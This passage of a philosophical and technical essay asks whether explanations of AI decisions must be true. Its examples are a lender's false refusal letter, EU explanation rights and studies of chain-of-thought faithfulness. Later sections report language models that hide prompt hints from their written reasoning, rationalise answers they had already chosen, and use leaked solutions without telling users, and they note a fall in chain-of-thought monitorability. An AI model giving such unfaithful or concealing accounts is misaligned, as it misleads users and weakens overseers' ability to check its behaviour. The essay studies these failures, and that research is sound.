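The false account passes a satisfaction questionnaire. Applicant 2 can sincerely agree that it is clear, complete and enough to show how the model decides. The questionnaire does not compare the account with the lender's rule, so the score would be the same whatever the rule contained.

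A prediction test makes that comparison only for the cases it includes. Applicant 2 now believes that the model refuses people with low incomes and approves everyone else. Suppose the test labels each person's income either low or acceptable and includes nobody with high debt.

| Person in the test | Applicant 2's prediction | Model's output |
|---|---|---|
| Low income, unlisted postcode | Refuse | Refuse |
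| Acceptable income, unlisted postcode | Approve | Approve |
| Low income, listed postcode | Refuse | Refuse |
| Acceptable income, listed postcode | Approve | **Refuse** |

If the test includes only unlisted postcodes, Applicant 2 gets every answer right and the false account passes. If it also includes listed postcodes, the last case reveals the error. Applicant 2 still gets three of four answers right, so the account fails only if the tester sets the pass mark above 75%.

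A tester could easily miss the decisive case, because if few applicants live in listed postcodes, a small random sample may contain none of them. To be sure of catching the error, the tester has to suspect that postcodes matter and include applicants who differ only in postcode. This tests the effect of an intervention on the postcode, so the test works best when its designer already has some of the causal knowledge that the explanation should have conveyed. Stating incomes as exact figures would give the tester another chance to catch the error, because Applicant 2 would wrongly expect the model to refuse someone with the same income, little debt and an unlisted postcode.

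Under Nyrup and Robinson's definition, whether an account counts as an explanation depends on its purpose. The false account fails if the purpose is to get the loan, because it leads Applicant 2 to infer that a higher income would bring approval. It succeeds if the purpose is only to help Applicant 2 accept the refusal calmly, just as the astrological account succeeded for the patient's relatives. Requiring explanations to be true as well would exclude the false account in both cases. Measuring task performance would also reveal the error, but only after Applicant 2 had found a better-paid job, applied again and been refused again.

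## Whether an explanation must be true as well as understood

The sentence "Your income was too low" satisfied Applicant 2 and could pass a badly chosen prediction test. Many philosophers would deny that it was an explanation, because it is false. But many accounts that XAI tools produce are also false in some respect, because they describe a complicated system as if it were simple. Requiring explanations to be entirely true would exclude those accounts too.

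### The strict view

Hempel and Oppenheim required every statement used to explain something to be true. One argument for this starts from the chemists who said that things burn by releasing phlogiston, a substance that does not exist. If false statements could explain, those chemists genuinely explained fire, and Ptolemy genuinely explained the motion of the planets. In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Páez sets out this argument but doubts that machine learning can meet the standard.

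In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin used the same standard against XAI. Many tools explain a system by building a *surrogate model*, a simpler model that imitates its outputs. Rudin argued that such explanations "must be wrong", because if a surrogate matched the original perfectly, nobody would need the original. This is a good argument against offering a surrogate as a copy of the whole system, but it doesn't apply to a statement about part of the system, which can be far simpler than the system and still be entirely true. For example, "The model refuses everyone with a low income" is true, even though it leaves out debt and postcodes.

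The philosophers Adrian Erasmus, Tyler Brunet and Eyal Fisher keep the truth condition and argue that explanations of neural networks can meet it. A derivation is still a derivation however long it gets, so a list of every weight and connection in a network, together with the input, explains the output by Hempel's standard. Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, objects that the list is not a law, since it describes one particular network and Hempel wanted laws to be general. Páez adds that nobody can verify the list, because many different sets of weights would perform equally well. The second objection is weaker, because anyone who has the finished network can read its weights, even though the training data may not settle which weights it ends up with. A lender that owns its model can therefore produce a true account of this kind, but no applicant could understand it.

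### Putting understanding in place of truth

Páez's case for relaxing the truth condition has four steps:

1. An explanation, as philosophers of science have traditionally used the word, must be true.
2. Nobody can give a true explanation of a single decision by an opaque model, because the decision depends on millions of interacting values.
3. People can understand something with the help of representations that are not literally true. A subway map distorts distances and the position of the tunnels, yet passengers understand the network better for it.
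4. XAI should therefore aim at understanding, and use simplified models to produce it.

The second step is too strong. A lender can rerun its model with one detail changed and find that an unlisted postcode would have changed Applicant 2's refusal to an approval. That is a true statement about a single decision, and the lender does not need to trace anything through the model to find it.

The third step depends on how far the lesson of the subway map extends. The philosopher Duncan Pritchard imagines someone who believes vandals burned down a house, when faulty wiring caused the fire. That person clearly does not understand why the house burned down. Páez replies with the example of an engineer who uses Newtonian physics to work out why a bridge collapsed. Newton's theory is strictly false, but it would be odd to say the engineer cannot understand the collapse. Páez concludes that understanding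 why something happened requires truth only in simple cases, where someone can identify all the relevant causes.

The two cases also differ because Newton's theory, though very slightly inaccurate about bridges, leads the engineer to the right cause, while the cause in the story about vandals is wrong. If the engineer had blamed an earthquake that never happened, the explanation would have failed however complex the calculation was. What Páez calls moderate factivism fits both cases because it requires only the central statements to be true, but it is difficult to say which statements are central.

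In the later chapter, Páez judges understanding by what people can do with it, such as using a system, repairing it or working out what would happen if something changed. Jaakko Kuorikoski and Petri Ylikoski, philosophers who defend a similar view, insist that the answers to such what-if questions be correct. Páez thinks this asks too much, because nobody can check many of these answers. This objection is fair for the economy or the climate, where nobody can rerun history, but much less convincing for a lender's model, which anyone with access can run on as many altered applications as they like. Once people can check the answers, the definition again requires truth, in that the listener must be able to draw correct inferences from the explanation, even if some of its sentences are only approximate.

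### Idealisation or rationalisation

Savulescu, Babic and Cohen argue that post-hoc tools are meant to give the actual reasons for a decision but give, at most, reasons that would justify it. Critics who share this suspicion call the results rationalisations, like the sensible motives people invent for an impulsive purchase.

The philosopher Will Fleisher breaks the charge into three claims. A surrogate calculates its outputs differently from the original system, it sometimes gives different outputs, and a model with both faults probably cannot provide much understanding. Fleisher grants the first two and denies the third, because successful scientific models have the same faults. The ideal gas law, for example, treats gas particles as if they never interacted. Such a deliberate distortion is called an *idealisation*. According to Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, Fleisher thinks the comparison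 fits feature-attribution tools because they simplify the system, flag which features made a difference, and focus on one causal pattern.

This answers the charge that surrogates can never explain, but it does not show that any given surrogate does, because a bad model also differs from the thing it represents. Sullivan illustrates the difference between good and bad models with a model of nitrogen pollution that the Dutch health institute RIVM built in 2021. To save computation, the model assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 km, but it let nitrogen from farms spread much farther. It therefore attributed too much of the pollution to farms and too little to highways, and RIVM later abandoned the assumption. The gas law also misdescribes its subject, but at low pressure and high temperature the interactions it ignores have almost no effect on the quantities it relates.

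On the account of idealisation that Sullivan borrows from the philosopher Michael Strevens, a model may distort only what makes no difference to the outcome. Let b be the original system, e the explanatory model and X the full set of input features. Sullivan suggests several ways to test whether e stays within the limit:

- **Map.** The two models agree on every input, so e(x) = b(x) for all x.
- **Elimination.** Removing any set of features Y that e treats as irrelevant leaves the system's decision unchanged, so b(X − Y) = b(X).
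- **Probability.** One of the other rules holds with a probability above some threshold t. This may be enough for a developer looking for bugs, but users may want the actual reason for a decision, not the most probable one.

The elimination test is easy to run on the lender's rule if removing a feature means replacing it with an acceptable value.

| Account | Features it treats as irrelevant | Output without them | Result |
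|---|---|---|---|
| To Applicant 1: "Your income is low" | Debt, postcode | Refuse | Passes |
| To Applicant 1: "Your income is low and your debt is high" | Postcode | Refuse | Passes |
| To Applicant 2: "Your postcode is on our list" | Income, debt | Refuse | Passes |
| To Applicant 2: "Your income was too low" | Debt, postcode | Approve | Fails |

The test detects the lie to Applicant 2 whether or not anyone found it convincing. The first answer also passes the test, even though it is misleading for Applicant 1.

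The map test has a blind spot of its own. LIME explains an output by altering the input many times, recording what the system does, and fitting a weighted sum to the results. Suppose that a tool of this kind tried all eight combinations of the lender's three conditions and counted them equally. The best fit, by the usual method of least squares, would be:

refusal score = 0.5 + 0.25 × LowIncome + 0.25 × HighDebt + 0.25 × ListedPostcode

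With a cut-off of 0.6, this formula reproduces all the lender's decisions, so it passes the map test. But it gives Applicant 1 a score of 1, which would fall to 0.75 if the applicant's income rose. Someone who saw only the scores would think the higher income had brought approval closer, even though the debt alone still guarantees a refusal. An auditor checking whether postcodes affect decisions can safely ignore this distortion, but it misleads Applicant 1, who wants to know whether a higher income would help.

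Real tools give more cause for concern. Sullivan cites a comparison in which even the best method only approached 85% agreement with the original model, and LIME often scored lower. Other researchers built classifiers so that neither LIME nor SHAP revealed their most important feature. Sullivan concludes that the leading tools probably distort some things that make a difference. The evaluation is qualitative, so it identifies a risk but does not measure how often the tools go wrong.

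The last of Fleisher's three features, the focus on one causal pattern, is the easiest to abuse because it lets an explainer leave out real causes that supposedly don't interest the listener. For example, advice on how to get a different decision typically leaves out whatever the applicant cannot change, such as race or gender, even if that was the main reason for the refusal. Sullivan accepts such omissions only if the text is clearly presented as advice and not as an explanation of the decision.

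### Accounts chosen because people will accept them

Some writers on software requirements accept some untrue explanations, not just simplified ones. Sheh and Monteath (2026), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, start from the idea that different applications need different explanations. Someone puzzled by a service robot wants to feel comfortable with it and make better use of it. An explanation that the person readily accepts can achieve this, as long as it plausibly fits the robot's behavior in the situations people are likely to see. Sheh and Monteath say such an explanation may be better than the true one for this purpose, but they insist on the true reason for accident investigations and legal compliance.

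An explanation that fits a system's behavior "wherever people are likely to see it" can still mislead them in unusual conditions. Suppose a hospital robot avoids a short corridor because the glass doors there confuse its sensors, but tells staff that the corridor is crowded at lunchtime. This explanation fits what they see every weekday. On a quiet Sunday, a nurse relies on it and expects the robot to take the short route with an urgent delivery, but is left waiting because the robot still avoids the corridor. Sheh and Monteath acknowledge that infinitely many explanations fit any finite set of decisions, and that users may be unable to tell an invented explanation from one that reflects the robot's actual decision process. The nurse therefore had no way of knowing when to stop trusting the robot's explanation.

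The division between applications is also unstable. For example, a refusal letter sent as a courtesy may become evidence once the customer complains.

Nyrup and Robinson, whose definition lets the purpose of an explanation decide how much accuracy matters, treat deceptive uses of explanation as parasitic on honest ones. A shopkeeper accepts a forged banknote only because most notes are real. Likewise, the false letter calms Applicant 2 only because people expect a lender's letter to give the lender's reasons, and such letters would stop calming anyone if lenders lied routinely. This is a good argument that deceptive explanation depends on honest explanation, but it leaves open whether the false letter is itself an explanation. The letter could fail to be one, as a forged banknote fails to be money, or it could still be one, as a lie is still an assertion.

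### Requiring both accuracy and comprehension

Many definitions require an explanation to be both true and understood. In a widely used 2018 survey of XAI methods, Riccardo Guidotti and colleagues describe an explanation as an interface between people and a decision-maker that is both an accurate proxy for the decision-maker and comprehensible to people. This excludes both the printout of weights, which nobody can follow, and the false letter to Applicant 2. Yet Guidotti and colleagues also list the lack of agreement on what an explanation is among the most important open problems in the field, in a passage that Páez quotes.

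Accuracy and comprehensibility both come in degrees, and for a complicated system more of one often means less of the other. Setting a minimum for each may not be enough, because an average accuracy score can hide the errors that matter. Suppose that one applicant in 50 has a listed postcode, and that a surrogate's rule is to refuse people with a low income or high debt and approve everyone else. This rule is easy to understand and agrees with the lender's for at least 98% of applicants, but it is wrong about everyone who was refused for their postcode alone.

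It is usually better to leave out part of a system's rule than to misstate it. "With the same finances and an unlisted postcode, you would have got the loan" is short, clear and true, even though it omits most of the rule. This approach fails when no short, true statement contains what the listener needs to know. Under a definition that strictly requires both truth and understanding, nobody can then explain the output to that listener. For high-stakes decisions, Rudin advises avoiding the problem by using a model that people can understand.

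Sullivan considers another solution, offering several partial models, as chemists do when they use two incompatible models of chemical bonds for different purposes. Sullivan doubts this would work outside technical audits, because several explanations at once can confuse people. The interviews by Xuan and colleagues support that doubt, since participants who saw three explanations side by side tended to keep relying on a favourite.

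### What European law requires

EU data protection law imposes both conditions on companies like the agency that scored CK. The Court of Justice of the European Union based them on her right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. The official translations of "meaningful" differ. The Dutch and Portuguese words suggest that the information is useful, the Romanian word that it is relevant, and the Spanish and Polish words that it is important. The English and German words can also suggest that it is easy to understand. The Court treated these meanings as complementary.

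The Court justified the requirement by the purpose of the explanation, which is to let people exercise their right to give their view of an automated decision and to contest it. They cannot do this properly without understanding the reasons for the decision. This resembles an effect definition, but it also requires the explanation to be accurate. The Court held that if the score the agency gave CK was not the one behind her refusal, the agency must explain how it arrived at the result of the actual profiling.

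The Court also held that a system's complexity does not remove a company's duty to explain, but it did not say what a company should do if it cannot find an explanation that is both accurate and understandable.

The Court suggests that a counterfactual might be enough, which would allow selective answers. If either a slightly higher income or a different postcode would have changed a scoring system's result, a lender could mention only the income and say nothing false. But the judgment also requires that people be able to understand which of their personal data the system used, and the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the case, adds "and how they have been used". Read together, these requirements would oblige the lender to disclose the postcode too.

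Recipients can seldom check such an account themselves. The Vienna court worried that the right would be useless if companies could supply incorrect information. Its expert proposed giving CK a list of scores the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could compare them. Such a list might contain other people's data or trade secrets. The Court of Justice held that a company that objects on those grounds must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. It also ruled that Austria could not keep a rule that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. An official may therefore see evidence for the explanation that the person who has to understand it does not see.

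Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, creates a second right, which covers most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* confirms that these include assessing people's creditworthiness.

| | Data protection regulation, Article 15(1)(h) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Decisions based solely on automated processing that significantly affect someone | Decisions based on a high-risk system's output that significantly affect someone, who considers the effect harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights |
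| Who must explain | Whoever controls the data processing | Whoever uses the AI system to decide |
| What they must explain | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | What part the AI system played in reaching the decision, and the decision's "main elements" |
| Form | Concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible | Clear and meaningful |

Article 86 contains no phrase like "actually applied", but an explanation would hardly satisfy it if it described a role the system did not play or elements that were not the main ones. The words "main elements" allow a lender to simplify, but not to replace one cause with another. "Your income was too low" would fail under both laws. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so it matters most when an employee makes the final decision while looking at a model's output.

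The date from which people can use Article 86 is not entirely clear. The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the obligations in Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for systems such as credit scoring. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* stresses that the general date did not move. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the right appears to have applied since August 2026. But Article 6, which determines which systems count as high-risk, is in the postponed part of Chapter III, so a lender could argue that Article 86 covers no systems until December 2027.

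## Language models that explain their own answers

A lender could replace its fixed rule with a language model that decides on each application, writes the refusal letter and answers the applicant's questions. Such a model would easily meet the exchange definition, because it can answer almost any why-question in clear prose and respond to objections. Establishing whether its answers meet a causal definition is much harder, because nobody has a readable rule to compare them with.

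A *self-explanation* is a language model's account of its own answer. The model may write it after answering, when someone asks for reasons, or before answering, as a *chain of thought*, a series of reasoning steps leading up to the answer. Models write chains of thought because a user asks them to think step by step or because their training rewarded it. The steps often make them better at problems such as mathematics.

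A language model generates text in small pieces and computes each piece from all the text so far. A chain of thought can therefore help cause the answer that follows it. An explanation written after the answer cannot have caused it, but may still describe its causes correctly.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that testers found the newest Claude models communicate more clearly than earlier ones. Clearer communication should improve exchanges, but it doesn't show that the models describe the causes of their answers correctly.

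### A causal standard for chains of thought

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, call an explanation faithful if it is a correct causal abstraction of the computation behind the output, meaning a small causal model that describes what the network did but may leave out unimportant details. They divide this standard into four conditions. In their running example, a model finds the perimeter of a right triangle whose shorter sides are 5 cm and 12 cm. It works out that the third side is 13 cm, adds the three lengths and answers 30 cm.

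- **Causal relevance.** Every step must matter to the answer. If someone replaced a step with its opposite and the model still answered 30 cm, that step would be irrelevant.
- **Causal dependence.** The answer must depend on the stated reasoning. Suppose the prompt contains a false hint that the three sides add up to 32 cm. If the model copies that figure into its last step without mentioning the hint, the steps it shows are not why it answered 32.
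- **Completeness.** The reasoning must disclose every critical cause of the answer.
- **Soundness.** The reasoning must meet the proper standards, such as those of logic or law.

Soundness fits poorly with the other three conditions and is better understood as a requirement for a justification. Barez and colleagues concede that it is not strictly required, since a model can reason badly, but they still treat all four conditions as jointly necessary. Suppose a model adds up an applicant's debts incorrectly and refuses the loan because of the total. A chain of thought that contains the mistake reports the cause accurately, and it is what a developer would want to read.

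The test for causal relevance can also miss a contributing cause, as it does for Applicant 1. That applicant's low income contributed to the refusal, but changing it alone would have made no difference because of the high debt. Language models often have several ways to reach an answer too. Barez and colleagues describe a test in which Lanham and colleagues deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a model's reasoning about the square root of 144, and the model still answered 12. The step may have had no effect, or the model may have reached the answer another way once the step was gone.

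### Experiments with hints

Most of the evidence against chains of thought comes from *hint experiments*. Researchers add a cue to the prompt that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, they know the cue made the difference, and they check whether the chain of thought mentions it. For example, a researcher might add "The branch manager expects a refusal" to a loan applicant's file. If the model then refused a loan it would otherwise have approved, but mentioned only the applicant's savings, its explanation would fail the test.

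Turpin and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind in 2023. They gave models prompts with multiple-choice example questions in which the correct option always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that letter for a new question even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models wrote detailed arguments for their wrong answers and never mentioned the pattern.

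Chen and colleagues later tested models trained to reason at length, and put the answer in the prompt as a hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. These rates depend on the test. In experiments by Chua and Evans, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the hints 59% of the time, while DeepSeek-V3, which was not trained to reason at length, mentioned them 7% of the time.

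A hint can also shape the steps a model writes. Lindsey and colleagues gave a model a trigonometry problem and the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation in which a cosine came to 0.8, which led to the answer 4. Their analysis of the network's internals showed that the model had worked backwards, choosing 0.8 because it would produce the hinted answer. A reader would wrongly conclude from the derivation that the model had used the cosine to reach 4.

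### How a model adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues also studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Using attribution graphs, they found that some features work like entries in a lookup table, such as one for adding something near 36 to something near 60, while others carry out calculations. When the researchers asked the model how it got its answer, it described the method children learn at school, adding digit by digit and carrying the one, and did not mention the lookup features.

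The school method justifies the answer, since anyone who follows it will get 95. As an account of what the network did, it is at best what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call behaviourally faithful, because it gives the same output by different steps. Barez and colleagues classify such cases as failures of completeness, where the account is "lossy, not false". That classification is right only if some of the features that calculate the sum do something like carrying. If none of them do, the account is false, because it includes a step that never took place.

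Barez and colleagues attribute the mismatch largely to how these networks compute. Many components work on a problem at once, but text can present only one step at a time, so a chain of thought can follow at most one of several simultaneous routes. They acknowledge that much of the evidence for this comes from small models.

Researchers still often rely on models' written reasoning. Barez and colleagues collected 1,000 papers from between April 2024 and June 2025 whose abstracts mention chains of thought, and had GPT-4o classify excerpts from them. In 217 papers, the main method or a safety argument depended on the chain of thought reflecting what the model had computed, as when researchers diagnosed a model's errors by reading its reasoning. Another 152 presented the reasoning to people as an explanation but built nothing on it. Of the 35 papers on medical AI, 14 relied on the reasoning.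 The overall figure depends on GPT-4o's classifications, but the team also checked the papers on medicine, law and finance, and robots by hand.

### Omission and unfaithfulness

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, replied to an earlier version of this argument, objecting that a hint experiment tests only whether a chain of thought mentions one particular cause. Any short account of such a complicated computation must omit something, so a chain of thought that leaves out the hint may be incomplete but accurate in what it includes.

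Zaman and Srivastava first repeated the usual experiment on three small models, with hints that attributed the answer to a Stanford professor, placed it in the prompt's metadata, or marked it with black squares. At least 80% of the chains of thought failed to mention the hint that had changed the answer. They then tested these chains of thought in two other ways. In one test, they replaced the whole chain with three dots, which changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings and in 60% in one. In the other, they made the model unlearn individual steps. For the smallest model, unlearning at least one step changed the answer in half or more of the cases they could test.

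The models then wrote 128 answers to each question. If a chain of thought leaves out the hint only because it is a compressed summary, some of the other attempts should mention it. The chance that at least one of 16 attempts mentioned the professor hint was close to 90% for one model but below 50% for the other two. With the other hints, more attempts made little difference. This suggests that the models could report the professor's opinion, but that something other than compression stopped them from reporting the metadata or the squares.

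Their last test measured how much of a hint's influence passes through the chain of thought. Let x be a question and x_h the same question with a hint. Let c and c_h be the chains of thought that the model writes for each, and let p be the probability it gives to the hinted answer. Averaged over many questions,

direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c).

Suppose p is normally 0.10. It rises to 0.25 if the model sees the hint but has to use its original reasoning, and to 0.30 if it doesn't see the hint but has to use the reasoning it wrote after seeing it. The direct effect is then 0.15 and the indirect effect 0.20. With the professor hint, Zaman and Srivastava found a significant indirect effect for all three models on every set of questions, even though the reasoning never mentioned the professor. The chains of thought therefore helped produce the answers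 and were not just rationalisations of choices the models had already made.

This answers the objection that chains of thought have no effect on the answer, but not the objection that they mislead. A lender's language model might see a listed postcode, write because of it that the applicant's savings are thin, and then refuse the loan because of that statement. The statement about savings is a real cause of the refusal. But with another postcode, the model would have called the same savings adequate, so an applicant who asks why the loan was refused rather than approved needs to know about the postcode. The hint plays the same role in these experiments, because the researchers selected cases in which it changed the answer. A chain of thought that omits the hint therefore leaves out why the model gave one answer rather than another.

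The result for repeated attempts is not very reassuring either, because a user normally reads one chain of thought, not 16. The language model that checked for mentions of the hint was also inaccurate. Its precision was 36% and its recall was 31%, so most of the mentions it reported were not real, and it missed most of the real ones. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the first two tests on texts that contained none of the hint's words and reached the same conclusions.

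Barez and colleagues accept that hint experiments can overstate unfaithfulness, but consider any notable amount of it dangerous. They also discuss the objection that the standard is too strict, since people often give reasons that did not actually influence their decisions. They reply that in important matters we can check people's reasons against documents and other evidence, and that we are free to examine a model's activations in a way we are not free to examine people's thoughts.

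### When the reasoning does the work

A chain of thought is more plausibly part of an explanation when the model could not have found the answer without it. A person can add 2 and 3 without writing, but needs paper to multiply two six-digit numbers, and the figures on the paper are then part of the calculation. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that a model's written reasoning tends to be faithful if the model needs it to do the task, and other work showing that a chain of thought can be "performative", continuing long after the model has settled on its answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) also connects the causal role of a chain of thought to the difficulty of the task. It tests for that role by inserting errors into the reasoning and checking whether they affect what the model writes next.

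Even on hard problems, a chain of thought can be necessary for an answer while its content has little to do with how the model found it. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by Pfau and colleagues in which models solved problems they had previously failed after they were allowed to produce meaningless filler, such as rows of dots. The extra text gave them more room to compute.

Some researchers value chains of thought whether or not they are faithful. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model copies a diagnosis from similar cases in its training data but gives textbook medical reasons for it. Those reasons help a doctor check the diagnosis, but they are a justification, and if the copied cases were misleading, the doctor would not learn where the error came from.

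### What current models disclose

Models also come across answers by accident, without a planted hint. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports coding tasks in which the solution was in files the model could open, such as a newer release of the same software. Mythos 5.1 used the leaked answer without telling the user 70.1% of the time. The card plots this rate both for all tasks and for only those in which the model found the answer, and does not make clear which rate is 70.1%. Either way, a user who read only the final message would often have thought that the model had solved the problem itself.

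Anthropic also scores "unfaithful thinking", but uses the term differently from Barez and colleagues. For Anthropic, it means behaviour in the model's reasoning text that would surprise, in an important way, someone who had seen only the output written for the user. The score compares these two texts, so a model could score well even if both left out the real cause of the output.

To look beyond a model's written reasoning, Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder, a tool that turns a network's activations into a written description. In some transcripts, the model reasoned at length about whether to take a harmful action, while the descriptions suggested that it had decided before it began reasoning. These transcripts came mostly from an early version of the model and had already been flagged as concerning, so they don't show how common this is. The tool's descriptions may also be wrong.

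OpenAI's model card for GPT-6 Astra describes a "substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor the model through its chain of thought, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

### Testing an explanation by prediction

Hint experiments are also limited to models that change their answers in response to hints. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, expect such changes to become rarer as models improve. They propose measuring simulatability instead, reasoning that a faithful explanation should help readers predict the model's answers to similar questions.

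This measure draws on both families of definition. Like the effect definition, it looks for an ability in the audience, but the ability is to predict what the model would do if the input were different. Researchers check these predictions against the model's actual behavior, so a comforting but false account earns no credit unless it helps the audience predict correctly. *Self-CTRL* (2026), which adopts the same standard, gives the example of a model that explains, "I refuse prompts if and only if they contain the word 'bomb'". That would be a poor policy, but if the statement is true, an observer can use it to predict exactly when the model will refuse too much or too little.

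An observer may predict many outputs correctly without any explanation, so Mayne and colleagues measure the improvement. They define *normalised simulatability gain* as

gain = (A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without),

where A_with is the observer's accuracy with the explanation and A_without the accuracy without it. Suppose that accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.79. The observer originally got 0.30 of the cases wrong, and the explanation corrected 0.09, so the gain is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30. A rise from 0.90 to 0.93 gives the same gain, because it also removes three-tenths of the errors. If accuracy fell from 0.70 to 0.64, the gain would be −0.20, and the explanation would have done harm.

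Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on seven sets of questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, whether an employee will soon leave, and whom a car should spare in an unavoidable accident. They paired each case with another that differed from it in no more than two respects, making 7,000 pairs in all. Five other language models then predicted the tested model's answer to the second case, with and without its explanation of its answer to the first.

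Every model's explanations improved predictions, with gains ranging from 11.0% to 36.5%, so the best explanations corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions. They helped most with questions about diabetes (42.8%) and least with the accidents (6.0%). Part of the remaining error was unavoidable because models sometimes answer the same question differently. Even allowing for that, one model's explanations achieved a gain of 34.9% when 91.0% was possible.

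Some explanations were highly misleading: all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading them. These made up between 5.8% and 15.1% of explanations in the ten models for which the paper lists results, and were generally most common in the smallest models. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car drive on and kill four men and making it swerve and kill four women. It let the car drive on and explained that, with equal numbers at risk, it followed the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it made the car swerve. The men died both times, so the stated principle cannot have determined its choices.

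An explanation might help simply because it is a sensible account of the problem, whoever wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a different family's model that had given the same answer.

| Family of models | Gain with the model's own explanation | Gain with another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
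| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations were better in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. The advantage can't come only from access to a private chain of thought, since the Gemma models showed the same advantage and do not produce one.

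The table can also be read more modestly. An outside model has no access to the computation it is explaining, yet its explanations provided about nine-tenths of the benefit. Most of what made the explanations useful was therefore available to anyone who knew the answer and understood the subject. The rest need not come from self-observation either. For example, a model that tends to give weight to age may do so both when it makes a diagnosis and when it writes about one, without consulting any record of how it reached the diagnosis.

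### Human predictors

The observers in that study were all language models. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, also tested people. Their 28 participants saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and predicted its answer to a related one. They then saw GPT-4's explanation of the first answer and predicted again.

Participants' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a normalised gain of only about 5%. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Participants did well when the explanation stated a criterion that also applied to the new question, but some abandoned a correct prediction because of an irrelevant detail. For example, one explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant inferred that GPT-4 would judge police officers to be in danger. Hong and Roth call such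 explanations "persuasive but not diagnostic".

The same kinds of explanation helped language models far more. Hong and Roth used two models as predictors, and the stronger improved by about 15 percentage points on average and the weaker by about 31. On the questions that people also answered, a language model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, not far above the 50% expected by chance. These results are a good reason not to assume that an explanation that helps a language model will also help an applicant. They don't prove that people would have gained as little in Mayne and colleagues' study, which used newer models and different questions. Hong and Roth's human sample was also small, and participants always predicted without the explanation first, so part of the change may come from seeing the question a second time.

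Another difficulty is that a program used as an observer may predict outputs without using an explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) found that language models could closely match the outputs of text classifiers when given only a description of the task and the names of the classes. They probably worked out the correct label themselves, and the classifier was usually right too. Mayne and colleagues' formula gives no credit for such guesses because it counts only improvement. But it can't correct for an observer that ignores a useful explanation and answers from its own knowledge, which would make the explanation look worthless.

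### What prediction leaves open

Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it added 36 and 59 shows the limits of this measure. Anyone who believes the model carries digits will correctly predict its answer to every sum it gets right. The account would score perfectly even though the network uses another method, and changing the numbers would not reveal the difference. To find it, a researcher has to look for sums on which the two methods would fail differently, or intervene inside the network.

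The gap is more serious when the hidden cause is objectionable. Suppose a lender's language model refuses people from certain areas because it associates those areas with an ethnic group, but explains each refusal by the area's high rate of unpaid loans. If the areas associated with that group are also the ones with high rates of unpaid loans throughout the lender's records, the explanation predicts every decision. Mayne and colleagues drew their test cases from real data to make them realistic, but real data would not separate the two causes here. As with the test for Applicant 2, somebody would have to suspect the other cause and construct a case to check it, such as an application from an invented area with many unpaid loans and a different ethnic makeup.

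Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, define an explanation as a claim about behaviour that experiments can test, not as an account of the computation inside the model. In one example, Gemma-3-27B described code containing a function that picks a random number. The function's two parameters were named "max" and "min" but did not act as a maximum and a minimum. In 26 of 30 attempts, the model said that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, when it actually returns values from 2 to 11. When the researchers' software renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the model made this mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts.

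"The names misled it" is a good causal explanation by Woodward's definition because it specifies what to change and what will happen. It leaves out how the names led to the wrong number. That hardly matters to a programmer who wants to avoid the mistake, but it would matter to someone who wanted to know whether the model had misread the code or had never worked through it.

Information from inside a network doesn't automatically improve predictions either. Karvonen and colleagues asked a language model to judge whether particular edits to a prompt would change another model's behaviour. It judged no better with any of three tools that read activations, including a natural language autoencoder like Anthropic's, than with the transcript alone. The tools' output usually mentioned both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but the autoencoder explicitly linked them as cause and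 effect for only 0.6% of the edits that did change the behaviour. The researchers did not let the judging model intervene on the network, so their result does not apply to explanations that interventions have confirmed.

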